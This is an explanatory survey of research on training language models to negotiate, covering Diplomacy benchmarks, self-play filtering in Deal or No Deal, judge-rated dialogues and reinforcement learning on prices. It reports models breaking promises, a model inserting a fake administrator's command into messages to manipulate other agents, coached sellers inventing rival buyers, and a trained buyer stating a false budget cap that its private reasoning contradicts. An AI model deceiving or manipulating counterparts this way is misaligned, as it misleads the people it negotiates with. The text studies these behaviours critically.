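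Newer language models can play Diplomacy, including the negotiation, without special training. In the benchmark from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score adds the years survived, the supply centres held and a bonus for an early win, so a player who survives to the final year, 1925, with five centres gets 30. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, and Google's small Gemma 3 model scored 29.4. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably play better.

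Talk seems to have held the strongest model back. Without talk, o3 beat Kimi-K2, the runner-up, by 3.1 points, but with it the lead was only 0.65, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from players it was on good terms with.

They also measured how often four of the models broke their promises, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another checked them against the orders that followed. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

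| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, the rate ranged from 35% for Gemini to 51% for Kimi-K2. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all its messages rather than of its promises.

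The researchers took the pattern as a sign that the models understand which promises would restrict them most, but incompetence could explain much of it. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while keeping a promise of support requires a correct support order, which the researchers found models rarely use and often get wrong. Their method counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so it can't distinguish a betrayal from a mistaken order.

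Simpler games remove that ambiguity. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in one-shot games where each model publicly announced an action and then chose one in private. The models chose a different action from the one they had announced in about 57% of the scenarios, and most of the models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. But in a one-shot game a deceived partner can't retaliate later, so the models had less reason to keep their word than a Diplomacy player.

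None of this shows how language models would do with people. The models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* played only against other models, and none had trained by self-play. *Richelieu* (2024) used self-play to improve an agent built on a language model, but tested it against other programs. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned three models on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the sender gained supply centres. This brought the models' mix of tactics somewhat closer to people's, although the models still offered too little reassurance and too few personal thoughts. The researchers judged only single replies, and didn't have the models play full games or talk to people.

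An experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy* shows the danger of relying on models as opponents. A model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral-Small. In some trials it could add a fake administrator's command to its messages, ordering the recipient to answer "Yes, my liege". The trick improved the recipient's attitude in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. Practice against such opponents would tend to reward the trick, but a person who received the same message would probably think the program had broken.

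## Training on the better-scoring self-play dialogues

Language models can negotiate in readable English before they have seen any games, so researchers can have them practise against copies of themselves without first collecting human conversations. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and the game Deal or No Deal in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, then had people play against the trained models. Their method, *filtered behaviour cloning*, repeatedly fine-tunes a model on those of its own games that scored above a threshold. Both players were always the latest version of the model, a form of joint self-play, which had ruined the language of earlier agents. GPT-3.5's English stayed readable. Its scores with people rose sixfold, mainly because it learned to complete the game rather than to bargain.

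### One round of training

The model started with written instructions and no sample negotiations. In early trials it had copied the tactics in any samples it saw, such as revealing its exact values, whether or not they helped. Each round then had four steps:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
2. The program saves each game twice, once from each player's side, which gives 1,000 dialogues with a score for each.
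3. It calculates the average score and discards every dialogue that didn't beat it.
4. It fine-tunes the model on the remaining dialogues, and the new version plays the next round.

Liao and colleagues ran up to ten rounds. In symbols, if R(D) is the score of dialogue D and R̄ is the average, fine-tuning makes

−Σ 1[R(D) > R̄] × log p(D)

as small as possible. The bracket equals 1 for a dialogue above the average and 0 for any other, and p(D) is the probability the model gives to the words of D.

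Lewis and colleagues' reward training accounted for how far each score was above or below the average. In filtered behaviour cloning, a 6 and a 10 count equally if both are above the average, and a failure has no effect. The method uses less of the information in the scores, but it needs only ordinary fine-tuning, which OpenAI offered its customers for GPT-3.5. A common variant, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), keeps a fixed percentage of the best-scoring attempts instead.

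### Three versions of the game

Liao and colleagues also varied how far the players' interests conflicted. If a player's items are worth X to that player, and the partner's items are worth Y to the partner, the player's reward is

R = X + wY.

With w = 0, this is the original game. With w = 1, both players receive the total and the game is fully cooperative. With w = −1, each player's reward is their own score minus the other's, which makes the game zero-sum. The table shows the three rewards for Alice and Bob's two books, one hat and three balls, with Alice's reward first.

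| Outcome | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the books and balls, Bob the hat | 8, 7 | 15, 15 | 1, −1 |
| Alice gets the hat and balls, Bob the books | 8, 0 | 8, 8 | 8, −8 |
| No deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the original game, Alice has no reason to prefer one of these deals to the other. In the cooperative game, both players want Bob to have the hat. In the strictly competitive game, Bob does better by refusing both deals.

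### Scores with copies and with people

Liao and colleagues recruited 60 crowd workers and collected 1,175 conversations between people and models. Most of each worker's pay depended on the points they scored. Lewis and colleagues had paid a fixed sum per game, with a bonus only for a perfect 10. Liao and colleagues found that this encouraged people to finish quickly.

The table covers the original and cooperative games. The scores after training are the best that Liao and colleagues report, and the other two measures were taken before training and after ten rounds.

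| Game and partner | Average score | Agreement rate | Games with a Pareto-optimal deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
| Original, with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

Two perfect players would average 7.5 points each in the original game and 15 in the cooperative one. Without this training, GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 when playing with a copy of itself, so the trained GPT-3.5 outscored a stronger model.

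In the cooperative game, the untrained model scored much higher with people than with a copy of itself, because people guided it, for example by suggesting a division. They had less reason to do this in the original game.

The cooperative score with people reached 11.6 and then fell before the tenth round. That score and the 64% agreement rate must come from different versions of the model, since together they would require about 18 points per deal. Further self-play had evidently begun to hurt the model's results with people.

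The sixfold gain in the original game also looks less impressive when compared with older results. The small imitation model from 2017 averaged 4.7 points with people, almost the same as GPT-3.5 after self-play. The rules and the pay differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training took GPT-3.5 from playing very poorly to about the level of a basic imitation model.

### Learning to finish, not to bargain

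Before training, GPT-3.5 often made invalid moves, such as claiming more items than the pool contained or sending a message and a division at the same time. The software explained the error and let it try again, but ended the game after five errors in a row. Errors occurred in 14% of the original games and 56% of the cooperative ones, and 22% of the cooperative games ended because of repeated errors. After training, fewer than 1% of games contained an error.

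The model also invented items and forgot what it had agreed to. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether each message misstated the player's own values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted the agreement. In games between copies of the model, the share of messages with any of these errors fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 sampled messages.

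Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception that Lewis and colleagues reported, and suggest that mostly honest messages are a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict. But the measure can't show that the model became more honest, because it counts deliberate lies and confusion together. A confused model will score better once it learns to keep track of the game. The measure may also miss sham concessions, since a player can ask for a worthless ball, planning to give it up later, without saying what it is worth.

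To check whether the model had learned to make better deals, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score in each game. For games with people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games and −0.04 when they removed the failed negotiations. Later versions reached agreement with people more often, but their agreements were worth no more. In games between copies of the model, removing the failed negotiations lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34, so any improvement in the deals did not carry over to people.

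The rates of Pareto-optimal deals also show no sign of better bargaining after training. In games with people, the untrained model reached a deal 13.3% of the time and a Pareto-optimal deal 8.9% of the time, so about two-thirds of its deals were Pareto-optimal. After training, 64% were. The published percentages are consistent with about 50 games for each model and only six deals for the untrained one, so the comparison is very uncertain.

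Newer models follow a game's rules from the start, so they may not need much of this lesson. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models negotiate coherently and often reach agreement, but give up contested positions after limited resistance. Selecting for agreement does not correct this tendency.

### What the threshold selects

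In the first round, the agreement rate is 6.8%, so 500 games produce about 34 deals, and the average score is 0.4. Scores are whole numbers, so every dialogue that earned even one point beats the average. The filter therefore treats a player who gave away almost everything the same as one who scored 10. The model learned to reach agreement first because, at this stage, the filtered dialogues could teach it to make a deal but not which deals are good.

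Once nearly every game ends in a deal, the average score rises to about 6 and the filter starts to separate high scores from low ones. If Alice takes 8 points and leaves Bob with 0, the model trains on her side of the conversation, where she makes the demand, and not on his, where he gives in. The filter also removes demands that end in deadlock, because they score 0, so the model can learn to hold out only from conversations in which its partner eventually gave way.

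Passing the threshold also depends partly on luck, because some lists of values make a high score much easier than others. If the average is 5.8, the 7–7 split that Bob offers in his game with Alice would pass on both sides, even though Bob would keep a book that is worth something only to Alice. In a game with two books, two hats and two balls, where both players value each book at 1 point and every other item at 2, any division gives them 10 points between them, so a 5–5 split wastes nothing. The filter would discard both sides of this efficient deal but keep the wasteful one, because Alice and Bob happened to want different things.

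Besides adding noise, this gives the model fewer examples of how to handle pools in which both players want the same items, the pools that require the most bargaining. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) describes the same problem in robotics. Choosing demonstrations by their raw score favours easy starting positions, and a robot trained on those demonstrations can fail when it starts from harder ones.

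A fairer filter compares each score with what a player could expect in the same situation. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers one such method, best-action imitation learning, which estimates the value of each situation and then keeps the actions that did well relative to that estimate. Some of the self-play baselines in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) calculate a separate average for each role. In Deal or No Deal, a simple version of this filter would play each pool several times and keep the best dialogues for each list of values.

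Li and colleagues selected human Diplomacy messages by their results. This method has a similar weakness, because a player may gain a supply centre when a neighbour collapses, whatever messages the player sent.

### Shorter talks and fewer words

Over the rounds of the original game, the model's dialogues got shorter and its vocabulary shrank. In the cooperative game, the dialogues got much longer and the vocabulary stayed about the same size or grew.

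Liao and colleagues suggest that the reward explains the difference. Cooperative players gain by telling each other everything, and the model often listed its exact values. In the original game, long arguments were more likely to go off track and end in no deal, so the filter removed them.

The method also encourages narrowing. Each round trains the model on a selected part of its own output. A phrase missing from the selected dialogues becomes less likely in the next round, and no human text is mixed in to restore it. This differs from language drift because the remaining words can keep their ordinary meanings. The narrower model still did well with people, so it may not have needed much variety for such a small game. Losing variety could matter more in a negotiation with more to explore.

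Some people didn't read the long cooperative messages to the end and entered a division that didn't match the model's. A copy of the model processes every word, so self-play never penalized long messages. This may partly explain why agreement in the cooperative game reached 91% between copies but only 64% with people.

### Strict competition

The model failed at the strictly competitive game. Average scores between copies are always zero in this game, so Liao and colleagues measured progress by having each version play 100 games against GPT-4. They found no real improvement. In preliminary games with people, about 95% of negotiations ended without an agreement, even though the agreement rate between copies had gone up.

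The copies had developed a private convention in which each entered the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that Bob gets the hat and Alice gets the rest. If both are copies, Alice enters the hat and Bob enters the rest, and the software accepts the deal because the entries still divide up all the items. If a person plays Bob, both players enter the hat and score zero. As with the separately trained DORA agents, the convention worked only with partners who shared it.

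Liao and colleagues blame the shortage of useful examples. So few games had positive scores that they loosened the filter to include deals with a score of zero, and an odd habit could easily spread in such a small set of dialogues. They conclude that the starting model must already succeed fairly often by the intended means. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2-70B, could not be trained this way because they scored too rarely in the first round.

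Self-play failed in the one version of the game for which game theory offers a guarantee. In this version, a player can always secure zero by refusing to agree, and any unequal deal leaves someone below zero. Good players therefore have little reason to make deals, so a method that learns only from completed deals has little data to learn from.

### Starting from human or GPT-4 dialogues

Liao and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on existing dialogues before self-play. They used 300 scoring games from the 2017 collection of games between people and, separately, a similar number that GPT-4 had played with itself. The table gives the average scores with people.

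| Starting dialogues | Game | After fine-tuning | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | original | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | original | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | cooperative | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10.5 |

Fine-tuning on the 300 human games alone raised the score from 0.7 to 4.8, about as far as ten rounds of self-play had. Self-play had therefore mostly substituted for examples of the game. When applied to the fine-tuned models, it raised scores by up to 1.6 points in the original game and 0.7 in the cooperative one, but all three models' scores fell in the third round. If each figure also comes from about 50 games, differences of around a point could be due to chance.

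Filtered self-play may be most useful as preparation for another method. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) fine-tunes a model on filtered dialogues between language models, then trains it further by reinforcement learning on price.

### Why the model didn't need human games

Earlier work on joint self-play suggested that a model trained without human games would become useless to people. Liao and colleagues offer three possible reasons why this didn't happen.

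One possibility is that ten rounds were too few for the model to become dependent on its own copy. The decline in the cooperative game before the tenth round fits this, as do the declines after the second round in the fine-tuned models. But the strictly competitive model developed its private convention within ten rounds, so stopping early is not enough to prevent such conventions.

Another possible explanation is that a strong language model is more robust, and that training brings out abilities it already has. The untrained model scored 4.6 points with people in the cooperative game, which supports this explanation, since the model could play reasonably when someone helped it past its errors.

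The third is that a pretrained model resembles a population of players, because it learned from many people's writing and can imitate different people. Practice with varied partners tends to make agents depend less on any one partner's habits. But Liao and colleagues did not test whether the copies behaved like different people, and the shrinking vocabulary suggests that they became more alike.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned the rules about valid divisions, which helps with both copies and people because the rules are the same. Earlier failures of joint self-play mostly involved conventions that players have to share, such as which enemy to attack or what a word means. GPT-3.5 already knew ordinary English, and players dividing six objects have little else to coordinate. The result therefore doesn't show that self-play would find human conventions in a game like Diplomacy.

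### Letting a judge choose

Deal or No Deal provides a score, but most real negotiations don't, and a score can't show whether a message was rude or an offer felt fair. A human or AI judge can assess both by reading the conversation.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 situations, and pairs of agents acted out each one ten times. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how far each character had achieved its goal. Wang and colleagues kept the top 20% of conversations within each situation. They had tried a single threshold for all situations, but it worked badly because some were harder than others. Selecting within each situation removes much of the luck that affects Liao and colleagues' filter.

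They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on its own best conversations, on GPT-4's best conversations, or on GPT-4's first and then its own. Each version talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 conversations based on difficult situations, and both GPT-4 and people rated how well it achieved its goals. The last column shows how closely the two sets of ratings agreed.

| Model | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people | Correlation |
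|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.86 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 0.73 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 rated the best trained model almost as highly as itself, but people rated it about a point below GPT-4. In the human ratings, its gain over the untrained model just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

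Selecting on an imperfect rating makes such a gap likely, because the chosen conversations include many that the judge overrated. If the judge's ratings and people's ratings are roughly linearly related with correlation ρ, conversations that the judge rates one standard deviation above the mean will average only ρ standard deviations above the mean in people's ratings. About three-quarters of the apparent advantage is real at a correlation of 0.76, but only a little over half at 0.58, so another round of selection would have a weaker signal. These correlations come from small samples, but they suggest that a judge becomes less reliable at rating a model that has trained on its ratings.

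Even so, people rated the best trained model significantly higher than the untrained one on qualities the filter hadn't directly selected for: believability, effect on the relationship between the characters, and respect for social rules. The goal rating of its partner, GPT-3.5, also rose, from 2.98 with the untrained model to 5.55 with the best trained one. The raters read transcripts, however, rather than talking to the model.

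A judge that rates only whether characters achieve their goals can also approve of bad conduct. Wang and colleagues examined nine conversations per model in which one character wanted to injure someone. Training Mistral on its own best conversations raised its average number of toxic words from 3.6 to 5.5, while the two-stage training lowered it to 0.9. The sample is tiny, but the increase shows why a judge needs to rate conduct as well as success.

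Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) had people do this kind of screening in *PRISMA*. ChatGPT wrote negotiations about job offers and camping supplies, and explained how the agent had interpreted and responded to the other person's feelings. Three linguists rated each dialogue on seven criteria, including fairness, naturalness and emotional intelligence. A dialogue entered the training data only if it scored at least 3 out of 5 on every criterion, so a good bargain could not make up for unfair treatment.

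The later rounds of training used a different filter and no self-play. A small Llama model wrote several explanations and replies for the same point in a conversation. Kajare and colleagues compared numerical representations of each reply and the reference reply, and kept those with a similarity above 0.8. They also trained the model to prefer close matches over replies with a similarity below 0.4. After each round, they trained the original Llama model on the enlarged collection rather than repeatedly fine-tuning an already altered model. Quality still peaked at the third round and fell at the fourth.

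Similarity to the reference is a weak substitute for a judge. Offers of $60,000 and $90,000 may score as similar even though they are very different bargains, and a reply that is better than the reference may fail because it differs from it. The filter mainly keeps the model close to ChatGPT's way of negotiating.

Three evaluators then each negotiated with the finished system 25 times. In the job negotiations, they rated the fairness of its outcomes 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for a version trained by reinforcement learning on the same preferences and 3.28 for a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

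Human judges also make mistakes. Kajare and colleagues print one job negotiation that received 5 out of 5 on every measure, including coherence. The agent offers fast promotion in return for "10 work hours per week", and the applicant objects to the extra hours. The offer is probably a garbled reference to a ten-hour day. The polite, sympathetic wording may have distracted the judges from the nonsensical terms, which a program checking the numbers would have caught.

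### Advice instead of training

A judge can also explain what went wrong. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), two language models haggled over a balloon. The seller opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, a third model, the critic, read the conversation and gave one player three suggestions. That player's next prompt included the suggestions and the earlier games, while its opponent, always GPT-3.5, started each game with no record of earlier ones. The models' weights didn't change, so the improvement lasted only as long as the advice stayed in the prompt.

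Across 500 games, the critic's advice raised the average selling price from $16.26 to $17.03 for GPT-3.5 and from $15.40 to $16.98 for Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. Three suggestions drawn at random from ten that the researchers had written worked about as well. Those suggestions were not tailored to the game, so this doesn't show that the critic was as good as a human coach. Buying was harder. GPT-3.5 and a smaller Claude model lowered the price by at most 50 cents, compared with $1.20 for Claude 1.3 and $3.00 for GPT-4.

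Over repeated rounds of advice, sellers got better prices but closed fewer deals. A seller who pays $10 for a balloon and always sells it for $16 makes a profit of $6. At $17 the profit is $7, but the seller earns less on average if more than one buyer in seven walks away. A critic that reads one game at a time and aims for a better price in the next can't directly account for these lost deals. A filter like Liao and colleagues' does, because every failed negotiation scores zero.

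The advice also changed what the players said. One critic told a seller to mention other interested buyers, although the game contained none. After advice to emphasise how special the balloon was, the seller described it as the work of "expert artisans". A buyer who had learned to act surprised at the price claimed to have seen a similar balloon elsewhere for $14. Fu and colleagues count such wording as more strategic, and it did go with better prices. A person buying a real balloon could reasonably call it lying. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have believed it.

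## Rewarding language models for the value of the deal

Reinforcement learning, unlike filtered behaviour cloning, can use the exact value of each deal, so a buyer that saves $26 gets more credit than one that saves $16. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to haggle this way in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used a form of fixed-partner self-play, in which one copy of a model learned to buy from another copy that never changed. The trained buyer got much better prices than larger models did, and at least some of its messages were untrue.

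### Turning a price into a reward

The model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It bargains over products from a collection of 930 Amazon listings, with 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer has a private budget, B, and the seller has a private cost, C. They have six rounds to agree on a price. A deal at price P gives the buyer the reward

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

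One of the test products is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, which leaves $32.76 to bargain over. The buyer's reward is 1 if it pays $23.24, 0.79 at $30, 0.49 at $40 and 0 at $56. The reward is also 0 if the two sides fail to agree, so the buyer scores the same for paying its full budget as for making no deal.

Sometimes the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, so no price suits both sides. Any deal the seller can accept then gives the buyer −1, the lowest possible reward, so the buyer should walk away. An offer above the budget or a reply in the wrong format also scores −1 and ends the negotiation at once. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in about 10% of the test negotiations, and the trained one in 0.1%.

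A program can calculate the reward because each reply contains a formal action, such as an offer of $30 or an acceptance, alongside the message. The software also blocks any reply in which the seller would go below its cost. This makes the seller firmer than the over-agreeable partner of 2017, although it can still give away almost all of its profit.

Each reply begins with private reasoning, which the software removes before it passes the message to the other side. The reward doesn't depend directly on this reasoning. But when a negotiation goes well, training makes everything the buyer wrote more likely, including the private reasoning.

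The training method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The buyer negotiates for each product eight times, and each attempt's credit is its reward minus the average of the eight. Suppose the eight attempts to buy the cologne produce two deals at $30, four at $40 and two failures. The average reward is 0.44, so the $30 deals each get a credit of 0.35, the $40 deals 0.05 and the failures −0.44. An easy product raises all eight rewards, so it gives the buyer no extra credit. The filter that Liao and colleagues used did not correct for easy products.

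Each of the 60 training rounds used 64 products and 512 negotiations. Liu, Chen and colleagues set the penalty for departing from the original model to zero, so the buyer, unlike the Diplomacy agents, had no anchor policy.

### Four phases of training

In the first 12 rounds, the buyer learned to open with low offers. The untrained model had usually opened with an offer close to its budget, which left almost no room to bargain.

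Between rounds 12 and 20, the buyer bargained too hard. The seller kept refusing, conversations dragged on, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The average reward levelled off because the failed negotiations offset the gains from a few very cheap purchases.

From round 20 to round 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. After round 30, the opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

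The reward formula explains why the buyer backed down. If the buyer can reliably get the cologne for $40, holding out for $30 raises its expected reward only if the seller gives in more than 62% of the time. The best amount of pressure therefore depends on how often this seller gives in. A buyer that practised with a seller who took offence more easily should settle on a gentler approach.

Liu, Chen and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasion. They argue that the buyer had learned to keep the seller engaged, citing longer conversations. Their own breakdown weakens this argument, because conversations where a deal was possible settled at a shorter length than during the deadlock, and only those where no deal was possible stayed long. They also didn't test the same offers with plainer wording, so the buyer may mainly have learned a better sequence of prices. The phases they describe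 come from one training run and might not recur in another.

### Better prices, fewer deals

The researchers tested the buyer on the 128 new products, first against the seller it had practised with and then against a seller played by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. GPT-5.4 used its high-reasoning setting in both roles. The deal rate counts only negotiations in which a deal was possible.

| Seller | Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate |
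|---|---|---|---|
| Practice seller | Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 73% |
| Practice seller | GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% |
| Practice seller | Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | Untrained Qwen3-30B | −0.27 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.41 | 75% |

The buyer had not trained against GPT-5.4, so its advantage carried over to an unfamiliar and stronger seller. But it lost a quarter of the possible deals, compared with 9% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer.

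These gains came at the seller's expense. When two sides haggle only over price, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller, and if they fail to agree, they lose the whole range between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget. The trained buyer left the practice seller about 15% of that range on average, compared with about 52% when GPT-5.4 was buying. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, its average share fell from about 73% to 34%, and the two sides together realised 75% of the available value instead of 91%.

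The researchers then instructed the practice seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. With the begging seller, the trained buyer scored 0.70 and reached a deal 77% of the time, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.38 and reached one 89% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the other models' softer response "artificial empathy" and count it as a weakness. If a person really were desperate, making some concessions might be more acceptable, but this reward treats them only as a loss. With the seller who refused almost every offer, the trained buyer still reached a deal 40% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

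Reward training doesn't always make a model bargain harder. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* trained two smaller Qwen models first by imitation and then for reward against a fixed frontier model. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the available value, but they closed fewer deals. Reward training reversed the drop in deals but also reduced their share somewhat. The paper attributes this to its reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly refusing a deal and accepting a losing one.

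The same paper also reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. The strongest bargainer had the largest share and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened far above its cost, then conceded enough to close. An aggressive opening offer therefore need not lose deals if the concessions come in time, at least against another language model.

### "I can go no higher"

The untrained buyer opened the cologne negotiation at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and revealed that this was its maximum budget. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0.

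The trained buyer opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. In its private reasoning, the buyer noted that $35 was under its budget of $56 and planned an offer of $30 as a "strong pressure point". It wrote to the seller, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer," and the seller agreed.

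The buyer claimed a $30 cap but could have gone $26 higher, and its reasoning contained the true figure. This makes the claim harder to attribute to confusion than the errors GPT-3.5 made in Deal or No Deal. The claim also seems to have affected the seller, which cited the cap in its private reasoning as a reason to accept. How much it affected the price is less clear, because the seller had already said $30 was its lowest price, which was also untrue, since its cost was $23.24.

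The reward doesn't penalise the false claim. The formula contains only the price, the budget and the cost, so an honest buyer and a dishonest one who both pay $30 get the same 0.79. If false claims about a limit tend to bring the price down, training will make them more common. The buyer's instructions were to spend as little as possible, and they didn't mention honesty.

Many people would accept a false "best offer" as ordinary haggling, but the reward would equally favour an invented rival offer or a made-up hardship if the seller believed it. The researchers didn't count false statements before and after training, so we can't tell from one conversation whether training made them more frequent. A penalty for misleading the other side, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues added for their house seller, would give the buyer a reason to avoid false statements.

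### Contracts with several terms

As in Deal or No Deal, both sides can gain when they negotiate a contract with several terms. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model as sellers negotiating such contracts, each with seven to ten terms. The two sides wanted opposite things on some terms, while on others each had its own preferred option, and they also differed in how much each term mattered to them. In one car negotiation, the buyer offered $40,000 for a sedan with a premium interior, and the seller was willing to accept if the deal also included a service plan and accessories.

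A seller's score runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and a failed negotiation scores −0.3. Training also included small deductions for badly formatted replies and for taking too long. Because even the worst contract scores higher than no deal, the seller never does better by walking away. This reward suits a study of bargaining skill but not a real seller, who may have other customers.

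The sellers trained with two frozen models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The test buyers were two models not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, and no people took part. Each seller played the same 1,152 test negotiations. The table gives the gains at two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Score before training | Gain at the lower rate | Gain at three times that rate |
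|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.42 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 | 0.43 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 | 0.53 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 | 0.54 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the lower rate, the larger models gained more. At the higher rate, the 4.5-billion model gained the most, so the first result is partly due to the lower rate suiting the small models badly. The two smaller models also have a different design from the larger ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. Before training, the 12-billion model scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.52) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.50) in the same role. After training at the higher rate, it scored 0.60.

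Tabacof and Joglekar also measured where the gains came from. For the two larger models at the lower rate, the buyer lost 88% and 93% as much as the seller gained, and the combined value barely changed. At the higher rate, the buyer lost only 55% and 48% as much, and the combined value rose. The sellers had the same selfish reward at both rates. Rewarding a model for its own side of the deal can therefore lead it to take value from the other side or to find better trades, and the seller's score doesn't show which.

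In an extra experiment, a good average hid overfitting. The researchers trained the smallest model at ten times the lower learning rate, and it gained 0.050 overall. Most of the gain came in negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the practice buyers. This seller began 53% of its turns with "I appreciate" and left fragments of computer formatting in 92% of them. Its practice buyers were other programs, and the reward penalised formatting errors only when they made the formal action unreadable.

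Training mildly penalised every seller for departing from its original model, but the size of the departure was a poor guide to such problems. The messy seller had a KL divergence of 0.313 from its original model. The 31-billion-parameter model trained at the higher rate reached 0.437 and still passed all four of the study's planned checks, including those on deal rate and formatting, so any limit on KL divergence strict enough to exclude the messy seller would have excluded this model too.

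### One model on both sides of the table

In all these experiments the partner stayed frozen, but researchers have also returned to joint self-play. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to play both sides of three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a small negotiation game. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every update to the model also changed its opponent, so the opponent improved as training went on.

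The two roles may not be equally easy. In noughts and crosses, the first player has an advantage, so a win by that player says less about its skill. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore keep a running average, b, for each role in each game, and give the moves a credit of

A = R − b.

If the first player's average is 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without separate averages, the model stopped reasoning before its moves after about 200 training steps and increasingly left that part of its reply blank.

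The main aim was to improve general reasoning, so the model didn't have to learn how people negotiate. On eight tests of mathematics and other subjects, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games raised the score only to 39.7%. The researchers also tested the model on seven unfamiliar games, but not with people.

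Joint self-play can stall even in zero-sum games. *Breaking the Impasse* examined this in a negotiation game where two players trade five kinds of resource and whoever has the more valuable collection at the end wins. This rule removes much of the reason to look for trades that help both sides. If a trade adds 5 to the value of one player's collection and 8 to the other's, both gain, but the first player moves closer to losing.

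As training went on, the model's rewards and the length of its games rose normally, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The copies had begun to play alike, and nearly every game ended the same way. If every game is a draw, the reward and the running average are both always 0, so A = 0 and the model learns nothing, however badly it plays.

The remedy, dual-scale evolutionary training, keeps two running averages, one that reacts quickly to recent results and one that reacts slowly. When the two averages agree and the results have also become uniform, the method treats training as stalled. It then scores the common result by subtracting the highest value the fast average has reached, and rare results by subtracting the lowest. If those values are 0.4 and −0.4, a routine draw gets a credit of −0.4 at full strength instead of 0, and a rare win gets 1.4 instead of 1, so unusual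 ways of winning spread faster.

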